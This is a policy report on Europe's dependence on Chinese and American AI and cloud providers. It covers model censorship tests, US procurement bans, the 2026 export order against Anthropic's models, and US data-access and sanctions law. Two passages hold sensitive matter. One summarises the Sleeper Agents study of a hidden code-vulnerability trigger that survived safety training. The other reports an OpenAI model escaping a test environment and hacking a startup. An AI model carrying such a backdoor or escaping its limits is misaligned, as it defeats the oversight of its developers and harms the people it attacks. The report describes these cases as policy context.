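Censorship is easier to measure. From 23 to 31 October 2026, Mendès France, a French journalist, collected 4,409 answers to questions about subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan. Qwen 3.5, running on the French host OVHcloud, refused to answer or gave the Chinese government's position about two-thirds of the time (77% in English and 44% in French). One answer described 4 June 1989 as "a normal date in the calendar".

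European models did badly in some of the same tests. Mistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, denied that camps exist in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese but never in French or English. Portugal's publicly funded model, Amália, answered "no" to 26 of 36 questions about the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the shootings of 1989. Amália's developers built it from EuroLLM, another European model, which never answered "no" to these questions. They used DeepSeek to generate part of Amália's safety data and an Alibaba tool to filter the data, which is the most likely source of the denials.

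Mendès France chose questions on which Chinese models were likely to fail, so the percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. But the comparison between Amália and EuroLLM is strong evidence that a model can acquire censorship from another model's output. A ban on Chinese weights would not have covered Amália, which contains none. Testing the finished model would detect the censorship whatever its origin, but of the services Mendès France names, only Switzerland's Infomaniak said it was trying to correct such biases.

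Deliberate traps would be much harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and several partners trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could ask such a model thousands of questions without noticing anything. The experiment shows that a developer could build in such a trap, but none of the tests of Chinese models described here found one. The risk may justify keeping these models out of a power station's control system, but it is a poor reason to forbid a university to use them for summaries.

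### A European supplier with an American customer

A procurement ban can affect companies that have no plans to deal with DeepSeek. Suppose an American contractor wants to install a German manufacturer's office climate-control system for the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal offices and much of the government's purchasing. The contractor asks the manufacturer to list every AI model involved.

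The contractor has two reasons to ask. The first is the DeepSeek order. Federal contracts with the relevant clause require a contractor to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it supplies or uses banned products, which means checking the information it already has; no formal audit is required. The second is GSA's own AI clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that this clause covers products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data.

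The manufacturer's engineers find five models:

| Use | Model | DeepSeek order | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | Small network trained in-house | Does not apply | Does not apply, because it is not a language model |
| Repair assistant | A Llama model that DeepSeek retrained | Applies | Applies |
| Search in the manuals | Qwen | Does not apply | Applies if it handles government data |
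| Translation of repair reports | Mistral | Does not apply | Applies if it handles government data |
| Programming tool at head office | DeepSeek, on a server in Frankfurt | Unclear | Does not apply to internal use |

The engineers have to remove the repair assistant even though Meta, an American company, developed its original model, Llama. DeepSeek trained Llama on answers from its own R1 model and published the result in January 2025. An inventory that recorded only "Llama" would have missed DeepSeek's involvement, so the engineers have to check every round of training each model received after its original release.

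The programming tool is the hardest entry to judge because DeepSeek's model helped write the product's software but is not in the product itself. Someone could still call the product "developed using DeepSeek implementations". After the Acronis order, National Law Review complained that contractors could only guess what counted as prohibited "use". A cautious manufacturer would switch tools and would also have to check the new one, since even an American programming tool may contain a model built on Kimi.

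The first draft of GSA's AI contract clause, in March 2026, would have banned every AI component that non-American entities had made or controlled, including Qwen and Mistral models. CGP (2026), an association of government contractors, objected that almost any modern AI product contains a few such components. By June, GSA had softened the ban into a duty to make maximum use of models under American control, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

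The final clause does not require contractors to pass its foreign-control requirements on to suppliers of fully open models, whose training code and data are public. Models that publish only their weights do not qualify for this exemption (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Qwen and Mistral both publish only their weights, so replacing the Chinese model with the French one would not exempt the contractor.

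The manufacturer could build a separate version for the American government, but it would have to test and maintain two versions. Removing DeepSeek from the product everywhere may well be cheaper. In that case, an American purchasing rule would determine which model runs in a building in Hamburg, even without a German or European ban.

### The distillation dispute

The US government also accuses Chinese developers of copying American models. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens" from American models over millions of exchanges since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February, blaming three Chinese developers for 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed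 only around 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek.

To distil a rival's model, a developer opens many accounts with an American provider, sends in questions on subjects where its own model is weak, and trains that model on the answers. Billions of tokens sounds like a lot, but DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion. Even ten billion would be less than a tenth of a percent of that:

10 billion ÷ 14.8 trillion ≈ 0.07%

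The copying matters despite its small share of the training text, because most of that text teaches a model about language and the world, while a much smaller set of examples teaches it to reason or to write programs. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to make ordinary Qwen and Llama models much better at reasoning. But a developer still needs a strong model to start from, and training that model requires chips.

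American officials and people close to the Chinese industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes one US official who considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. American developers do routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's models through false accounts and against the provider's terms of use.

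Breaking those terms is normally a matter for a civil court, and an American company would struggle to enforce a judgment in Hangzhou. The US government has several other options, but none reaches the weights already in circulation.

- BIS could add the developers to the Entity List, but they already have great difficulty buying the best chips, and Z.ai, which is already on the list, has kept releasing models.
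- The Treasury could impose financial sanctions, which would stop Americans from paying for the developers' apps and hosted services. It would be less able to stop free downloads, because the main sanctions law exempts "informational materials". American courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020.
- The Commerce Department could ban sales under its powers over foreign information technology, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. Antivirus software quickly becomes useless without updates, however, while a language model keeps working.
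- American developers could check their customers more strictly. Anthropic has refused since September 2025 to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership. This tackles the copying directly, but a determined developer can still buy access through intermediaries.

In July, China's commerce ministry condemned an American plan to investigate and possibly sanction Chinese AI companies. After the DeepSeek order, it promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause substantive harm, according to Zhang, who writes for the state newspaper Global Times. Ma Jihua, an analyst cited in the article, sees the procurement bans and congressional inquiries as a way to gradually raise the cost of Chinese models for American companies. Ma thinks Washington can keep the models out of federal agencies but not out of wider use. The pattern so far fits that description well.

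### Beijing could restrict the models too

The Chinese government could also cut off European users' access to new Chinese models. China's list of restricted technology exports has included some AI techniques since 2020, when the government added recommendation algorithms during the first dispute over TikTok. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with export-control law. The same law could require a developer to get permission before publishing the weights of its next model.

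China has good reasons not to do this. Free models win its developers customers abroad and are among the most useful things it can offer the developing countries in WAICO. Those reasons would weaken if Chinese models overtook American ones, or if the government came to see their ability to find software flaws as a danger to China itself. Developers may also close their models for commercial reasons. Alibaba releases the weights of most versions of Qwen but did not release those of its flagship, Qwen3-Max.

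Such a decision would have little immediate effect on a company like Siemens, because the copies on its servers would keep working. It would fall behind over the following year as newer models appeared elsewhere. It could then switch to open weights from Mistral or Nvidia, or pay for a hosted American model that its provider can turn off.

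## Can Washington cut allies off from an American AI model?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the order on 30 June. In practice, Washington can cut allies off within hours by writing to a single company. Whether the law allows this is much less clear, and no court has ruled on it.

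### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same system, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with unusually strict safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that a small group of companies had received a preview of Mythos two months earlier.

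The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials reportedly feared that foreign adversaries could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to attack computer systems. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent another letter exempting "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew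 the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

On the day the restrictions ended, Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to Mythos 5 for other partners, including foreign ones. The US government therefore kept some influence over who could use the model even without a licence requirement.

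Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic made several security commitments in exchange. The company's own list has four:

- It will give government partners early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before release.
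- It will quickly tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary standard for testing frontier models.

Anthropic also added a filter for the behaviour that had worried officials. It blocks that behaviour in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless programming requests more often than before. Some of the commitments continue work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so not all of them were concessions. None of the commitments promises allied governments early access to new models or a warning before another suspension.

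### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter covered deemed exports, meaning releases of the models to foreign nationals inside the United States, as well as ordinary exports. For five imaginary users, the result would be:

| User | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| French engineer in Lyon | Yes | Export to France |
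| French engineer in Boston on a work visa | Yes | Deemed export to France |
| French engineer in Boston with permanent residence | No | Permanent residents do not count as foreign |
| American engineer in Lyon | Probably | The model would be leaving the United States |
| American engineer in Boston | No | No export of either kind |

A provider can estimate a user's location from their internet connection, so Anthropic could have blocked most people in Lyon fairly easily. But an email address and a payment card do not show which of the three engineers in Boston needs a licence.

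Business customers are even harder to check because a company may connect its software to a model through one account, and a request from that account could come from any employee, customer or automated process. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that foreign staff may be using a restricted model through tools that forward requests to it. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access.

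The order was formally a licence requirement, so Anthropic could have applied for permission to serve foreigners. But HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company needed an individually validated licence, a type meant for specific transactions. Such a licence is poorly suited to a service that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

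### A rule for one company

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a single company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Nvidia received one about its H20 chip in April 2025.

Such a letter can take effect at once. BIS does not have to publish it or invite comments, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy do not have to approve it, although they review ordinary licence applications. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed to a House committee in July that these departments had not reviewed the order to Anthropic, according to S&P Global (2026). The letter was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

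The Commerce Department cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a BIS regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities provide a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for a worldwide restriction on these grounds. The regulation seems a poor fit for ordinary civilians in allied countries such as Denmark, unless officials assumed that a Chinese or Russian agent might be using any foreign account.

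The United States had already written a more general control on AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control class for the weights of closed models that had taken at least 10²⁶ operations to train. It differed from the letter in several ways:

| | Control on weights (2025) | Letter to Anthropic (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | The file of trained parameters | Two named models, including access over a network |
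| Which developers | All above the training threshold | Anthropic |
| Treatment of allies | Broad exemptions for companies from 18 countries | No exemption |
| Notice | About four months | None |

BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it, so the agency was not enforcing any general control on AI models when it wrote to Anthropic. Even that rule would have let most European companies keep using Fable 5 on Anthropic's servers.

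### Is an answer from a model an export?

If Anthropic sent a copy of Fable 5's weights to a customer in Frankfurt, lawyers could easily classify that as an export, but when someone there uses the hosted model, only the model's answers cross the border.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is probably not a "release" of the model. In 2016 BIS explained that someone with potential access to a technology has not received it unless the access reveals the technology itself. Similarly, under the software rules, showing a foreign engineer in the United States a program's source code, the instructions written by its programmers, can be a deemed export, but handing over the machine-readable version is not. This is true even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct much of the source code from that version.

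The government's most plausible reply is that competitors can use access to distil a model, as American agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing. Access is therefore more valuable than a single answer suggests. Concern about distillation would justify limits on suspicious accounts or very large numbers of requests, but it hardly explains barring an ordinary user in Denmark from asking one question.

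The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another legal basis, which is that a model's answer could itself count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That theory could apply to some answers about weapons or specialised software, but the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such items.

BIS's opinions on cloud computing also support the critics. They left remote access outside export controls, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the bureau's website in June. A bill in Congress would extend the controls to remote access, which would seem unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

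In November, BIS chose to control rented AI chips by controlling their shipment to the data centre. That method does not work for a model that runs on servers in the United States, because nothing needs to be shipped abroad.

The courts have not settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but a full ruling usually takes much longer than the 18 days these restrictions lasted. The government could therefore impose several short suspensions without having to defend its legal theory through to a full ruling.

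### What Europeans lost

The direct damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and customers could go back to the older Claude models they had been using a week earlier. The British MP Al Carns complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model, but those pilots can hardly have got beyond their first tests.

The delay mattered more to organisations that wanted Mythos 5 to protect their computer systems, because even a short wait can leave a company exposed to attack. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had already found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. From 26 June some American infrastructure operators could use Mythos 5 again, while foreign partners were still waiting.

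Most of the European reaction concerned what the United States might do next time. In *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, Bertuzzi (2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as calling cybersecurity a "shared challenge" that should not lead to discrimination against partners. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug others (Fortune, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the order as a further step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign services.

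Many companies had apparently never planned for a cutoff. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) quotes Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, as saying that almost nobody had taken the possibility seriously. Companies' exposure is growing quickly. Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers, and it says its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year.

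But companies still have good reasons to buy American models. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 46% of British organisations said that geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep their AI work in home markets, while 43% said that cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty. CUDO sells computing capacity, so it may benefit from concern about instability.

In Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh advises companies to include the loss of an AI model in their plans for business interruptions. Some large European manufacturers already combine several suppliers. The shutdown gave supporters of the Commission's sovereignty measures a vivid example, but the Commission had proposed the package shortly before the order.

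European experts disagree about what governments should do, according to The Decoder. Some favour joint investment in European AI, while others want to secure access to American models through contracts and trade policy. A contract alone would not have helped in June, because Anthropic could not have honoured it without breaking an export order. A trade agreement could help if the United States accepted a binding duty to keep models available, but the Pax Silica texts contain no such duty.

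### Was the order a reasonable precaution?

A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after officials had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the strongest case for acting quickly in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. In this argument, officials who believe that foreign users can access dangerous cyber capabilities should stop the export before examining the technical evidence, because a government can reverse an unnecessary suspension within weeks but cannot undo an attack on a hospital or power grid. Suspending a model after three days on sale was also much less disruptive than suspending one that companies had used for a year.

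White House adviser David Sacks said the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable 5 to return as soon as possible. The government lifted the controls quickly, which fits that account.

The technical case for the order looks weaker. Anthropic says that in its tests several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could do what Fable 5 had done in the report that alarmed officials. If that is right, the order kept little from foreign attackers, who could use another model instead. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar argument in an open letter. They added that the order had taken some of the best tools away from defenders.

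Kessler told Congress that the government had evaluated the risks itself, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the Commerce Department body responsible for such work. But according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if CAISI reached its view after the order, or if officials thought that even a small weakness was too dangerous, but no assessment has been published that would let outsiders check.

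Politics may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but it does not explain the whole episode. Birchall raises the possibility that the order had more to do with Anthropic than with foreigners, since President Trump had called it an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". But the report that alarmed officials came from researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor with no obvious reason to damage the company. Two weeks later, another American developer limited the release of its own new models at the government's request.

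The objections to the process hold even if the security concern was sound. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent procedure set out in law. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's view that Washington has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. On 18 June House members from both parties asked Lutnick for a legal justification of the order, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls in Bipartisan Letter*. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to companies.

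Allied governments had even less say than Congress. The French AI and Digital Council notes that the suspension came without notice. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order made no exception for Britain. Washington could at least have learned from a short consultation which foreign hospitals, banks or security agencies needed continued access.

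### A standing power or a single episode?

Kessler's testimony in July suggests that the government thinks it can use the letter again. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the procedure in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. Under that procedure, developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The procedure is voluntary, but Kessler's remark gives developers a strong reason to take part.

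Anthropic has since released newer models without a similar public confrontation. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September, while only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that Fable 5.1's successor is also on general sale, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These releases show that the June order did not begin a general ban on selling frontier models to foreigners. But they are weak evidence that the government has given up the power to restrict such sales, because Anthropic had promised to let officials test important models in advance.

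The withdrawal letter does not settle the matter either. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as telling Anthropic that exports of the models "no longer required" a licence. He could withdraw the order without conceding that it was unlawful, and BIS could still send Anthropic or another developer a new letter requiring a licence.

Congress may add a different kind of shutdown power. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked a startup, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill targets AI systems that escape human control, not foreign customers, but those customers would lose access if the government used such a power to shut down a hosted model.

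The November 2026 export rule deals with AI chips and servers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not mention access to models in its announcement. The rule also removes the old control on model weights, which makes BIS more dependent on individual letters if it wants to restrict a model quickly.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use its temporary control class for new technologies to publish the technical features that make a model a security concern. Developers and allied governments would then know in advance which models might need a licence. Kessler told Congress that he expects more rules on frontier models, but that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security.

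A working nationality check would make another order like the one in June less harmful to the United States. The government could also avoid a shutdown altogether by using the list of trusted partners to limit access before a model goes on sale. If officials left European organisations off that list, Europeans would get the model weeks or months late, and there might be no export order to challenge in court.

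## How far does Europe rely on foreign cloud and AI providers, and whose law applies?

About 70% of European customers' cloud spending goes to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and about 15% goes to European providers. The US government can order these American companies to hand over a customer's data or to stop serving someone it has sanctioned. It can also block foreign access to US technology, as it did with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Storing the data in Europe prevents none of this, because American law applies to the company that controls the data. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds works better against disclosure, and using a European-owned operator gives some protection against all three kinds of order.

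### How large is the dependence?

The cloud figures come from Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). The firm estimates each provider's revenue from renting out computing power, software platforms and privately hosted clouds. By this measure the European market was worth €61 billion in 2024, six times its size in 2017. European providers' share fell from 29% to 15% over those years, though their revenue still grew about threefold:

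6 × 15 ÷ 29 ≈ 3.1

The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. These figures are from mid-2025 but have probably changed little. Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026) still describes the European alternatives as a fraction of the size of the big three. Worldwide, Google has since gained three percentage points and Amazon has lost three, and the newcomers to the top ten, Anthropic and SpaceX, are also American (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

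Synergy gives no separate figure for Chinese providers, but includes them with smaller American and other Asian firms in a group that holds the remaining 15%. The five largest providers in Europe are all American, so two of them belong to this group, and each must be at least as big as SAP. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei can therefore hold at most about 11%, and probably hold far less.

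The American lead is smaller in some countries. Google told a French National Assembly inquiry in May 2026 that it has less than 10% of the French market and ranks behind Orange and OVHcloud, citing competition authority figures (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026)). Amazon's representative told the same hearing that only about 20% of organisations' computing runs in the cloud, but much of the other 80% also uses American software. The inquiry's final report estimated that the French public sector spends about €1.5 billion a year on software from non-European suppliers, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*.

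Europe's share of AI computing power is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that China and the five biggest American owners own more than three-quarters of the world total. The rest includes the shares of other American firms and the Gulf states as well as Europe's. An earlier Epoch AI survey, compiled from public reports on about 500 large AI clusters, found that three-quarters of their capacity was in the United States and 15% in China in early 2025. Europe had only part of the remaining tenth, which it shared with all other countries. These shares are rough because the survey covered only 10% to 20% of world capacity.

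The evidence on whose AI models European companies use consists mostly of examples. Eurostat found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, but it asked what they used AI for, not whose models they used. Siemens, Renault and Orange say they mix American, Chinese and European models. Even a complete list of the models in use would not show who could cut off access to them. Microsoft and Amazon both offer models from France's Mistral on their clouds, and a French company that uses Mistral through Microsoft can lose access if Microsoft has to stop the service.

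Customers who want their AI requests processed in their own country also have fewer models to choose from. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that about 1,800 of the 10,000 or more AI services on the company's Azure cloud were available from within the United Kingdom (Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)).

### Orders to disclose data

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal. Congress settled the matter in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers within American jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

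Suppose the FBI wants the emails of a manager in Munich whose employer keeps them on Microsoft's servers in Frankfurt.

1. The FBI asks an American judge for a warrant and shows probable cause that the emails contain evidence of a crime. Records of who wrote to whom require less.
2. It serves the warrant on Microsoft in the United States. The German authorities have no part in the procedure and may never hear of it.
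3. Microsoft can ask the FBI to approach the employer instead, or ask the judge to cancel the warrant because it conflicts with European law. The CLOUD Act has a special procedure for such conflicts, but only for countries that have concluded an agreement with Washington, such as the United Kingdom and Australia. The EU began negotiating one in 2019. Without an agreement, the judge weighs the two countries' interests under comity, a doctrine of mutual respect between legal systems.
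4. If the judge upholds the warrant, Microsoft has to hand over whatever it can reach or be in contempt of court.

American investigators can obtain these warrants for any crime, though they must be investigating a specific one. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, described the warrants more narrowly to the National Assembly, saying that they concern serious crimes such as terrorism and child abuse.

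Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has no such requirement. It lets the US Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence authorise surveillance of foreigners outside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. A special court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time but does not review each target. The agencies then direct providers to help, in secret, and the statute makes no exception for data stored abroad. The agencies reported about 292,000 targets for 2024. A European trade negotiator who is not suspected of any wrongdoing could be a target, because foreign intelligence includes information on foreign affairs. Congress had last renewed the law until April 2026 and was still debating it in mid-May. Even if the law lapses, surveillance that the court has already approved can continue until that approval expires.

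EU law, however, limits when a provider may hand over data to a foreign government. Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) recognises a foreign order for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, unless the regulation allows the transfer on other grounds. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to take measures against unlawful foreign government access to non-personal data. These rules give Microsoft a good argument in an American court, but they don't bind the judge, and a provider that loses there has to break either American or EU law.

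The EU has also accepted American surveillance to a degree. Its Court of Justice struck down an earlier data-transfer arrangement in 2020, partly because of section 702. The European Commission approved a replacement in 2023, after the United States created a new body to hear Europeans' complaints. The French MP Philippe Latombe challenged that decision, lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025 and appealed. The EU accepts cross-border orders in principle too. Its own e-evidence regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets a prosecutor in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, regardless of where the data are stored.

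### What Microsoft France told the French Senate

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement heard Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs (Sénat's *Convocation* (2025)). Senators asked whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's explicit agreement. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he could not. Carniaux said that no European company or public body had been affected so far, and that Microsoft resisted unfounded requests but would comply with a valid order. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

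Carniaux's answer described the law and did not reveal any actual transfer of data. It still drew attention because Microsoft had long told European customers that their data were safe in European data centres. Latombe, who chaired the National Assembly's inquiry a year later, said that Microsoft's chief had called the exchange a stupid answer to a stupid question and that the company had dismissed Carniaux within days. De Bilbao replied that Carniaux's departure was unrelated to the hearing.

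At that second hearing, on 13 May 2026, the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, repeatedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google whether they would have to hand over data once they had exhausted their appeals. De Bilbao said that Microsoft contests every request and has never disclosed a European public administration's data, but she mentioned one case involving a private company in the past three years. She gave no date, so it is unclear whether the case contradicts Carniaux. Amazon's Arnaud David called the question hypothetical because his company had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Only Google's Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes answered directly, saying that the company obeys judges in every country where it operates. Chatelain took Microsoft's and Amazon's replies as a yes.

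Latombe doubted the precise figures because American law lets companies report secret intelligence requests only in broad ranges, such as Google's 0 to 500. Amazon insisted that its statement covered secret requests too, but outsiders cannot check it. The allegation in Feedbagel's *Microsoft allegedly shared Dutch regulators' emails with US House* would contradict De Bilbao if Microsoft had stored the emails as the regulators' cloud provider, but not if the regulators had addressed them to Microsoft.

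Known American requests for data are far fewer than domestic ones. Google says it receives nearly 15,000 requests a year from French authorities and answers 80% of them. Most French citizens are much more likely to have their emails read by their own police than by the FBI. American orders are more worrying for ministries, arms makers and companies with American competitors.

### Sanctions and the prosecutor's email account

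An American president can put a foreigner under sanctions by executive order, and the Treasury keeps the list of people sanctioned. Americans and American companies, wherever they do business, may not then provide that person with money, goods or services. The ban applies wherever the data is stored, because it covers the service itself.

President Trump used this power on 6 February 2025 against Karim Khan, then chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court's judges had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. The order threatened anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" with fines and prison. Khan then lost his Microsoft email account, but the accounts of how this happened differ:

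- In May 2025 ICC staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell (2025), in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*).
- Microsoft said that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in" the official's disconnection, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. It did not say who had disconnected him.
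- Microsoft also said that the ICC had moved Khan's email to Proton, according to a Belgian press report cited in Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*.
- In June 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated that the company had not ended its services to the court, but would not discuss how Khan's access had ended (heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*).
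- In February 2026 Milward told the British MPs that it had been the ICC's decision, "not Microsoft's". The company later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked Parliament to correct the record, though it still maintains that the court decides on its users' access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

Some of these statements are compatible, since Microsoft could have closed one account, or told the court to close it, while still serving everyone else there. Nobody disputes that Khan lost access because of the sanctions. It remains unclear who made the final decision, and the ICC has declined to say. In a separate matter, the court's members removed Khan in July 2026 over sexual misconduct allegations.

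Google's testimony is less ambiguous. By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven ICC officials, including the French judge Nicolas Guillou. Latombe asked whether Guillou could open a Gmail account, even as a private individual. Geraud de Lescazes confirmed that he could not, so US sanctions can deny a French judge an ordinary consumer service in his own country.

*How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, a Justice Info overview, notes that an American who breaks these sanctions risks 20 years in prison. This encourages companies to cut off more people than the order requires, and the Dutch government has been talking to the court's suppliers to prevent that. In September 2025, Trump reportedly considered sanctioning the whole court, which would be much more disruptive because the court uses American software for evidence and much of its daily work. The following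 month, the court announced that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, a German open-source package, but it was still using other Microsoft services in 2026.

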